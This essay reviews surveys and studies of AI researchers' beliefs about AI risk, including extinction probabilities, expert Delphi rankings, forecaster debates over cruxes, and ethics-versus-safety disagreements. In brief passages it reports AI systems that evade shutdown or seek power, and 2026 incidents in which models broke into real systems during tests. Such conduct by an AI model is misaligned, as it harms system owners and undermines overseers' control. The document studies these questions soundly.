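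The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, who suspected that a few powerful voices were giving the public a false picture of the field. They collected 43,325 AI papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of the papers' authors in June and July 2024. They analyzed 4,260 completed surveys, 77% of them from people at universities and other research organizations. These came from 4.3% of the people invited. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

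One question let respondents write whatever they liked: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three of them. These are some of the results:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
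| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% as a corrective to the safety camp's focus on speculative dangers. It shows that very few researchers think first of extinction, but the exact figure depends on how finely one divides the answers. The existential-risk category excludes a respondent who feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" and another who wrote that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety". Adding the categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety fears would bring the total to 12% at most. Other worries would also grow if combined this way. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

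The ethics camp's main concerns came up only slightly more often than the safety camp's. Only 4.5% of answers mentioned bias, but the question allowed just one worry, so respondents who named something else may still think bias is important. When the same survey asked whether regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, almost everyone agreed.

The researchers were much more hopeful about AI than the British public. About 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of people in a 2023 poll by the UK's Office for National Statistics. But when given a list of possible harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social contact. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked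 in 92 countries.

O'Donovan and colleagues also infer that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase, and not as a potential superintelligence. The worries about misuse and jobs fit this reading, but it fits less well with the finding that about 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so some of those who agreed may have had something modest in mind. Still, a person can expect AI to become extraordinary and worry about what people are doing with it now.

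### The chance of an extremely bad outcome

The 5% figure comes from an older survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered to pay participants and received 2,778 responses, or 15%.

Survey respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst result was 5%, and the mean was 9%. About 38% of respondents gave it a probability of at least 10%.

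Each respondent also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", chosen at random:

| What respondents put a probability on | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 47% |
| Human inability to control future AI causing it | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 41% |

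These answers are inconsistent. The second probability should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, and a gap of four percentage points could be chance. But because people tend to answer in round numbers, the gap was enough to make the median 10% for the second question and 5% for the other two, which makes the famous 5% less precise than it sounds.

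About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. A person can expect AI to turn out well and still think it might end in disaster.

When the survey's results appeared in January 2024, headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Several researchers criticized the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from a "doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that machines would surpass people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected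 that the questions invited speculation about extinction without describing how it would happen, and so drew attention away from more urgent problems.

Dietterich's complaint about assumptions applies to the question with five outcomes, but respondents were not asked to assume such machines in the three questions in the table, and the answers to those were as high or higher. Van Erven is right that the questions contain little about how people would die, but the second one includes a mechanism, and respondents did not find extinction less likely when they read it.

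Margaret Mitchell, who lost her job at Google after the paper "Stochastic Parrots", pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The criticism is fair, since the survey claims to represent the field, but those conferences are much smaller than the ones included, so adding them would probably not have changed the median much.

Other critics pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports effective altruism, partly funded the survey. People who worry about extinction might also have been keener to respond to it. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, replied in its *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit on seeing the word "extinction". Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly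 interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median answer was also 5%.

That last result is good evidence that activists did not produce the 5%. But it also means that people who had hardly considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else, so the number seems less like a forecast than a way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". In another study, college graduates gave probabilities nearly a million times lower after reading examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that anyone who meant a tiny probability would probably have typed 0 or 1, and that people who had thought more about AI's effects gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. These points are reasonable, but people who find the danger plausible are also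 more likely to think about it.

The respondents might not have forecast well even if they had thought carefully. They expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI was solving such problems within three years of the survey. Grace and colleagues warn that the answers are not a reliable guide to the future. They are better evidence of what researchers were willing to say in 2023, when few put the danger at zero.

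### How 3% and 5% can both be true

The 3% is a share of people, while the 5% is the probability that a typical person gave, so the same group could produce both. Suppose 97 of 100 researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and are nearly certain that it is spreading disinformation now. Asked for their greatest worry, they name disinformation, unemployment or some other problem they can already see. The other three put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and name that. O'Donovan and colleagues would report that 3% of this group worry most about existential risk, and Grace and colleagues would report a median probability of 5%.

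In the 2023 survey that produced the 5% figure, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with about 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were not set correctly ranked seventh, below worsening inequality and biased systems.

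A member of the safety camp might find it baffling that anyone could believe there is a 5% chance of human extinction and worry more about deepfakes. A 5% chance of losing all eight billion people amounts to 400 million deaths on average, more than the population of the United States.

There are several possible explanations. Few people worry in proportion to expected deaths. Some respondents may have expected the danger to come long after they were dead, since most versions of the question set no deadline. Others may have thought that nobody could do much about it yet. In the same survey, 54% said the possibility that advanced AI might give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Some may also have answered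 5% without believing it in a way that affected how they felt or acted. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, and the last one should make the safety camp cautious about relying on the figure.

Each side can make the field seem to agree with it by quoting only one number. Most researchers, when asked, did not dismiss the possibility of a disaster, which someone quoting only the 3% leaves out. Quoting only the 5% omits that most of the same people expected AI to do more good than harm, and that 55% of those asked thought other people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

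The headlines about AI wiping out humanity also misstated the question, which asked about extinction or something comparably bad. AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind, and some wrote about other disasters in their comments. A researcher who fears that a dictator will use AI to rule forever might reasonably have given a high probability without expecting humanity to die out.

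In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents thought that society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. The survey defined this research broadly, as work aimed mainly at minimizing the potential risks of AI. Half of the respondents saw an example about bias, but this made no difference to their answers. The 70% must have included many researchers who would never have named extinction as their greatest worry.

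### Present and future risks on one scale

Risks like disinformation and extinction are easier to compare when people rate them in the same way. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts on AI risk to do this for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

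The expert panel for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* included researchers, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers from banks. To qualify, an expert needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The organizers could track 826 of their invitations, and 163 of those (20%) led to a completed survey. Other people volunteered or came through professional networks.

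The experts considered 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, job losses, environmental damage and AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. On average they claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24, so few were specialists in a single harm. These five risks had the highest average severity if nobody took extra precautions:

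| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

False information and dangerous capabilities have almost the same average, although false information is much less likely to lead to catastrophe. Experts could therefore agree on every probability and still rank the two risks differently. Those who looked only at the worst outcomes would rank dangerous capabilities far higher, while those who looked at the average would rank the two about equally.

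The percentages are less alarming than they look next to the 5% from 2023, because "catastrophic" covered much more here. It included, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Both a very expensive wave of cyberattacks and human extinction would count, so the scale can't reflect the safety camp's central claim that extinction would be far worse than even a terrible disaster that humanity survives.

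Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Added together, these chances would exceed 180%. They should not be combined, according to a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026), because the categories overlap and one disaster could count under several. For instance, an AI that helped terrorists build a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

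The experts then assumed that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment. The safety camp often focuses on the first two, and critics of the AI industry have more often stressed the other three.

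The experts also chose the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks appeared most often, but on only 26.8% of the lists, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5%. Asking how worried people are can produce a different ranking from asking how much harm they expect. For example, relying too much on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by average severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because people could choose risks outside their expertise, or because the severity scale missed something they cared about.

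Risk specialists are not typical AI researchers. People who volunteer for a study of AI's dangers probably worry about them more than most, and each expert rated only the risks they had chosen to study. But the panel is useful for seeing how people who have thought about the subject disagree. On average, the experts expected "substantial" harm from most risks. They differed most over how likely a catastrophe was, especially from misaligned AI and other dangers without precedent.

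### Two worldviews or a range of opinion?

Field (2025) argues in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that AI experts hold one of two worldviews. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly authors of papers at a leading conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

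Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that we can always turn AIs off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The "uncontrollable agent" view is that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

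A correlation between beliefs doesn't show that experts belong to two groups, because it can also arise from a continuous range of opinion. Tall people tend to be heavier, for example, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy type and a short, light type. Showing that there are two groups would require evidence that many experts hold views near each end of the range and few hold views in the middle.

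The published results suggest a range of views more than two separate camps. Average agreement with the statement about tools was 3.06, almost exactly the midpoint. The spread of answers to the five statements that define the two views, measured by standard deviation, was between 1.03 and 1.32. It would have been about 2 if half of the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed. This rules out two camps at opposite extremes, but a milder split is still possible.

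Many respondents also held beliefs from both worldviews. About 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated but real could sensibly agree with both. The average industry respondent also leaned toward agreeing with both, with scores of 3.57 and 3.71.

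Safety researchers did stand apart, averaging 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics. But every average Field gives for them is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven people answered. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program that Field also took part in. A sample this small, drawn mostly from one program, can't show how united the whole safety camp is.

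Field suggests that skeptics are often unfamiliar with the safety literature. In the survey, people who knew less about it were less concerned. One of the concepts tested was instrumental convergence, one of the two theses behind Bostrom's argument about superintelligence. The abstract exaggerates the experts' ignorance of this concept by reporting that only 21% "had heard of" it. The results section gives 21% as the share who knew it well or fairly well, and a table shows that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

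Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about advanced AI have more reason to read about it. In any case, familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings, including a passage by Stuart Russell on misaligned AI and a news article that did not mention extinction. None of the readings clearly changed people's minds. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the Russell passage might have had more effect if ignorance were the main obstacle.

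Larger surveys also show a range of opinion. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 5% chose "much slower" and 16% chose "much faster", while the other 80% chose roughly the current speed or a moderate change in either direction. About 64% gave a probability above zero to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, the strongest split also explained only a small part of the variation in respondents' views.

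The 2024 survey's results make it hard to sort researchers into camps. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, people who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than those who did not to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% vs. 1%). They were also more likely to worry about privacy (5% vs. 2%) and much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Belief that AGI was inevitable was therefore associated with one concern from each camp and with the accelerationists' favorite policy, although these differences do not show that the same individuals held all of these views.

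The terms "tool" and "agent" may still help describe what people disagree about. A researcher who pictures AI as a better search engine will answer questions about control differently from one who pictures a machine with plans of its own. Most of the experts in these surveys seem to hold a view somewhere between the two, or a bit of each.

### How much depends on who answers

The sharpest contrast is between AI researchers in general and people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

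Part of this gap comes from the wording. The question did not mention AI, so the answers should cover every cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but considered permanent disempowerment much more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another did not count people as disempowered if their considered preferences still had a major influence on the world.

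But most of the gap is probably due to who was invited. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible is unlikely to build a career on preventing it or be invited to such a meeting. The answers are a good guide to what some of the safety camp's leaders believe, but not to what AI experts in general believe. Selecting people differently can lower the figure. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while AI experts in the same study gave 3%.

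Even this selected group agreed on little more than the existence of a serious problem. Their probabilities ran from 5% to 95%. When asked where their community should direct more effort, 43 of the 59 chose preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship. On average, they leaned slightly toward putting less effort into the danger that misaligned AI itself would take over, although those who expected AGI soonest leaned toward putting in more. The question was about what to change, so they may have favored neglected problems over the ones they feared most. Some had also read memos by prominent colleagues urging more work on human takeovers. Still, their answer is surprisingly close to the safety camp's critics' long-standing complaint that AI gives too much power to too few people.

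## Do the camps differ over facts or over values?

Suppose a foundation can pay for only one of two programs. Program A is certain to save 1 million people from an early death. Program B would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people on Earth by one hundredth of its current value. If that chance is 20%, program B saves 16 million lives on average (0.20 × 0.01 × 8 billion). If it is 0.12%, program B saves 96,000 on average. The two programs save the same number on average if the chance is 1.25%. Two advisers who both want to save as many lives as possible will therefore recommend different programs if one believes the chance is 20% and the other believes it is 0.12%.

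Now suppose the advisers agree that the chance is 20%, but the people program A would save are among the worst-off in the world. One adviser therefore counts each of their deaths as 20 deaths. To her, program A is worth as much as saving 20 million other people, so it beats program B even at 20%. The advisers agree about every fact and still disagree about what to do, because they have different values.

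The foundation could not tell from the recommendations alone whether a dispute was over facts or values, and surveys of researchers' worries have the same limitation. Telling the two apart requires asking people for their reasons.

### Two months of argument

One of the most thorough attempts to explain the disagreement over AI risk was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to pin down why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran it in April and May 2023. As Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the study included 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical of the danger. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the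 project. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in a tournament the year before.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

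The two groups barely changed their estimates. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The same team later published a version of the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

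Misunderstanding explains little of the gap. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments for both sides, and the lists mostly matched. Both groups could explain that killing everyone is hard, that the case for extinction is largely theoretical, and that people might stop a dangerous AI in time. They could also explain that nobody knows how to solve alignment and that competition gives companies a reason to be careless.

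The match was not perfect, though. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned group's case left out the group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. This omission is important because the two ways of framing the problem can produce very different estimates. If a disaster requires four independent failures, each with a 20% chance, it will happen only 0.16% of the time. If survival requires three independent successes, each with a 90% chance, at least one will fail 27% of the time. These invented numbers are close to the two groups' real estimates, and each calculation looks reasonable on its own. A concerned participant called the two ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure".

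### The search for a crux

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds about the larger dispute. They wanted cruxes that would have answers by 2030, so that the groups could learn something before it was too late to matter. With the organizers they came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on a few dozen. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and what they would then think the chance of an existential catastrophe was. These are the medians for six of them:

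| Will this happen by 2030? | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: skeptics | Risk if yes: concerned | Risk if yes: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy an expensive AI system that has sought power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of a few famous problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
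| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |

The first question did the most to bring the groups together, but only slightly. Its effect was typical for one pair of opponents, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the answer was yes, Blake's estimate would hardly change and Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30.3 points. If it was no, Yael's would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2. Their combined forecast gave yes a 22% chance, so they should expect a gap of about 21.7 points after learning the answer, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues,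 who measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 5.35%.

So the best crux would help mainly if no such abilities appeared for several years, which would reassure the concerned group. No crux did much better, which is unsurprising. A person who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance should expect her later estimates to average 0.1%, so she cannot consistently think it more than 10% likely that she will soon raise her estimate above 1%. If the two sides could expect a single question to settle the matter, they would already disagree less.

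Some questions that people often argue about made no difference to the median participant on either side. These included whether the US economy grows by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government requires companies to test AI systems before release.

The last two rows of the table show a problem of trust. The concerned group would be greatly reassured if leading alignment researchers became less worried, but the median skeptic's estimate would not change. The skeptics would raise their estimates tenfold if other superforecasters became worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think, plausibly, that participants took a change of mind as a sign of good new evidence. But each group assumed this mainly about people who reasoned as it did.

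### Different expectations about how the world changes

The groups agreed about more than their headline numbers suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, by causing extinction, halving the population or making people's lives very bad. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The main difference was in the timing:

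| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The skeptics expected everything to take longer. They thought robots would lag behind software, businesses would be slow to adopt new systems, and many important tasks would still need people even after AI could do most mental work. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

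These dates reflected different assumptions about what normally happens. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that elaborate predictions usually fail. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, an 80,000 Hours article on the project, adds that they saw the world as more resilient to catastrophe. The concerned group started from the observation that many large mammals died out when humans arrived on their continents, and thought AI might drive us to extinction in the same way. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves.

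Rosenberg and colleagues describe the concerned group as more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, and present this as a difference in worldview. Another commenter on the forum suggested a simpler explanation, that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while someone who expects things to continue as before can point to the record. One would have to watch the groups argue about something other than AI to know whether their attitudes to theory really differ.

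None of this looks like a clash of values. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. But the study could easily have missed such a clash, because it collected probability estimates, not preferences. Some participants said AI displacing humans would not necessarily be bad, which hints at a difference in values.

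The study also tested people who doubted the risk, not the AI ethics camp. A superforecaster who thinks extinction unlikely may have no interest in discrimination or workers' rights, and an AI ethicist may object to estimating the probability of extinction at all. The results are therefore weak evidence about why Timnit Gebru and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree.

### What happened to the cruxes

By December 2026, at least one of the questions had an answer. It concerned a list of famous mathematics problems that included the Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove in November. By the participants' own account, this result should hardly affect their views on catastrophe. It also counts against the idea that the concerned group simply expected faster progress, since they had thought such a result half as likely as the skeptics did.

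The answer to the question about forecasting also seems increasingly likely to be yes. "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reported a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems.

The incidents in which AI systems broke into computers matter more to the dispute. Besides the hacking that OpenAI disclosed, Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) described four cases in which the company's models entered real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted signs that they were not. Autonomous hacking is one of the examples of "power-seeking behavior" in the question about disabling an AI system, but the answer is yes only if the developer then tries to disable or destroy the system. Stopping a test would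 probably not count. The incidents also don't settle the question about copying, resources and shutdown, which requires an evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to conclude that models can do all three.

The incidents illustrate a difficulty that Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw. When people read a question about an AI that resists control, those who expect AI to be dangerous will imagine an alarming event, while those who don't will imagine one that only technically meets the definition. A concerned participant could see the 2026 break-ins as early signs of what theory predicted. A skeptic could reply that the models were hacking as they had been asked to, on a poorly configured network.

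The skeptics' record on the speed of progress is poor. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. AI reached that level in 2025. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored a year and a half of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off.

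A person who forecasts AI capabilities correctly may still be wrong about catastrophe. But many skeptics thought catastrophe was unlikely this century partly because they expected the most powerful systems to come later, and one said he would think very differently about the 22nd century. Anyone who reasoned this way and now expects those systems sooner should also assign more of the risk to this century. The skeptics also predicted, however, that warning signs would appear in time for people to respond. Some have now appeared, and how people respond will test that prediction more fairly than the pace of progress does.

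### Disputes in which values matter more

Another study covers a wider range of disputes but examines them less closely. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to analyze interviews from Lex Fridman's technology podcast. The models broke each guest's argument into premises and sorted them into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. They then compared optimists with pessimists to see which premises clashed.

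The clashes over existential risk were mostly about causes and forecasts. Yann LeCun, for example, expects people's AI assistants to block manipulation by hostile AI, much as a filter blocks spam. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require enormously complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast dangerous abilities will arrive and whether people can recover from mistakes.

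Values and definitions played a larger part in the debate over AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, cites evidence that it makes users less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements, but questioned whether relief from an artificial partner is the good that people are looking for, which more data on loneliness would not settle. Arguments about jobs could involve disagreements over both facts and values. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they differ over the factual question of whether displaced workers will recover without help. They also differ over how much stability is worth giving up for progress, which is a question of values.

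These results are consistent with the adversarial collaboration, but the method may understate the role of values. Guests left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. People often leave a value unstated because everyone shares it, but sometimes they wrongly assume that everyone does. A podcast focused on science and technology will also draw out technical arguments. Two human coders checked the models' work for a sample of 30 speakers, which makes the extraction more trustworthy but doesn't rule out bias in the choice of guests.

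### Where the ethics and safety camps differ

The fullest comparison from the ethics camp is by Bristow and colleagues, who propose four differences that remain once stereotypes are set aside. The first, which may be the root of the others, is over how likely AI is to escape human control. The safety camp thinks people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control. The ethics camp considers this impossible or negligibly likely for the foreseeable future. A person's view on this affects how urgent they think the problem is, how they would divide funding, and even whether people who warn about it seem sincere to them.

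This fits what the camps have written. The "Stochastic Parrots" reply called powerful digital minds imaginary, and few people would write that if they thought such minds had a 20% chance of ending the world. But it is hard to say how wide the gap is, because the large surveys have no separate results for the ethics camp. Field's clusters of "tool" and "agent" beliefs overlapped heavily among AI experts in general, and the camps' beliefs could overlap in the same way.

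The second difference is in values. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety camp's work as mainly utilitarian, because it aims to protect as many people as possible, including future generations. They call the ethics camp's work prioritarian or egalitarian, because it puts the people who bear the heaviest burdens first. They infer this from what the camps work on, without surveying either camp's values. That is weak evidence, since an adviser might choose program A because of her values or because she thinks a catastrophe unlikely.

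Giving priority to the worst-off also has less effect than it seems to. A catastrophe that kills everyone kills the worst-off too, so the adviser who counted their deaths 20 times over made a mistake if she counted everyone in the catastrophe only once. Suppose a tenth of humanity is as badly off as the people program A would save. The average death in the catastrophe then has a weight of 2.9 (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1). With that weight, her choice still depends on a question of fact, which is how likely the catastrophe is. If the chance is 20%, program B is worth about 46 million to her, more than twice as much as program A. If the chance is 0.12%, program B is worth less than 300,000, and she should choose program A.

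Other values could still lead her to program A at 20%. She might think that stopping an injustice matters more than preventing an accident, or that a company has a stronger duty to stop harming people now than to reduce a risk to everyone later. Much of the ethics camp's writing treats discrimination as a wrong that someone is committing, not just as an amount of suffering. Conversely, anyone who thinks the loss of all future generations would be at least ten times as bad as 8 billion deaths should choose program B even at 0.12%. Many AI ethicists reject this longtermist view, and better forecasts would not resolve that disagreement. But a safety researcher who expects disaster within a few decades doesn't need that view to choose program B, because the deaths of people alive today are reason enough.

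The third difference is in culture, which fits the camps' separate origins and helps explain why they misunderstand each other. The fourth is less convincing. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the ethics camp believes developers can help with social problems, even though these are hard, while the safety camp doubts that developers can solve even technical ones. But the pause letter rested on the assumption that developers could stop if they chose to, and Anthropic's founders started a company because they thought it mattered who built the technology. Safety researchers disagree among themselves about how much developers can do.

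Bristow and colleagues give a longer list of what the camps have in common. They think that both want responsible development, worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, want input from many disciplines, support many of the same policies, and fear that mistakes made now will be hard to undo later. Some of this agreement leaves room for different views of what the shared terms mean, since almost everyone favors responsible development. The shared worry about competition is more substantial, because accelerationists deny that competition is a problem. The claim that both camps think technology companies usually fail to take ethics seriously seems too strong, given how many safety researchers work for such companies and hope to improve them from within.

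A more direct test would ask members of both camps to choose between programs A and B, first assuming a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and then a 20% chance. If ethicists still chose program A at 20%, the camps would disagree about more than facts.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

The clearest dispute over facts is between two works published in April 2025. "AI 2027", by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and soon create superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" predicts gradual change under human control.

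The two sets of authors compared their views that November in a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI 2027 group thought that AI could transform the world within a decade, perhaps even building swarms of machines around the sun to collect its energy. They expected progress to be continuous but to speed up sharply once AI could do AI research. The AI as Normal Technology group expected ordinary economic growth, a little each year.

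Several assumptions separate the camps. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, lists six claims by Narayanan and Kapoor that the group rejects. Two are about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor think that there are strict limits on how fast AI can improve, and that people will take a long time to adopt it even when it works, partly because they will worry about safety. Two more are about superintelligence and control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is meaningful or possible, and they think control can keep people safe even from an AI with bad aims. The last two are about what to do under uncertainty. The AI Futures Project objects to setting aside risks because they are "speculative" or not yet close.

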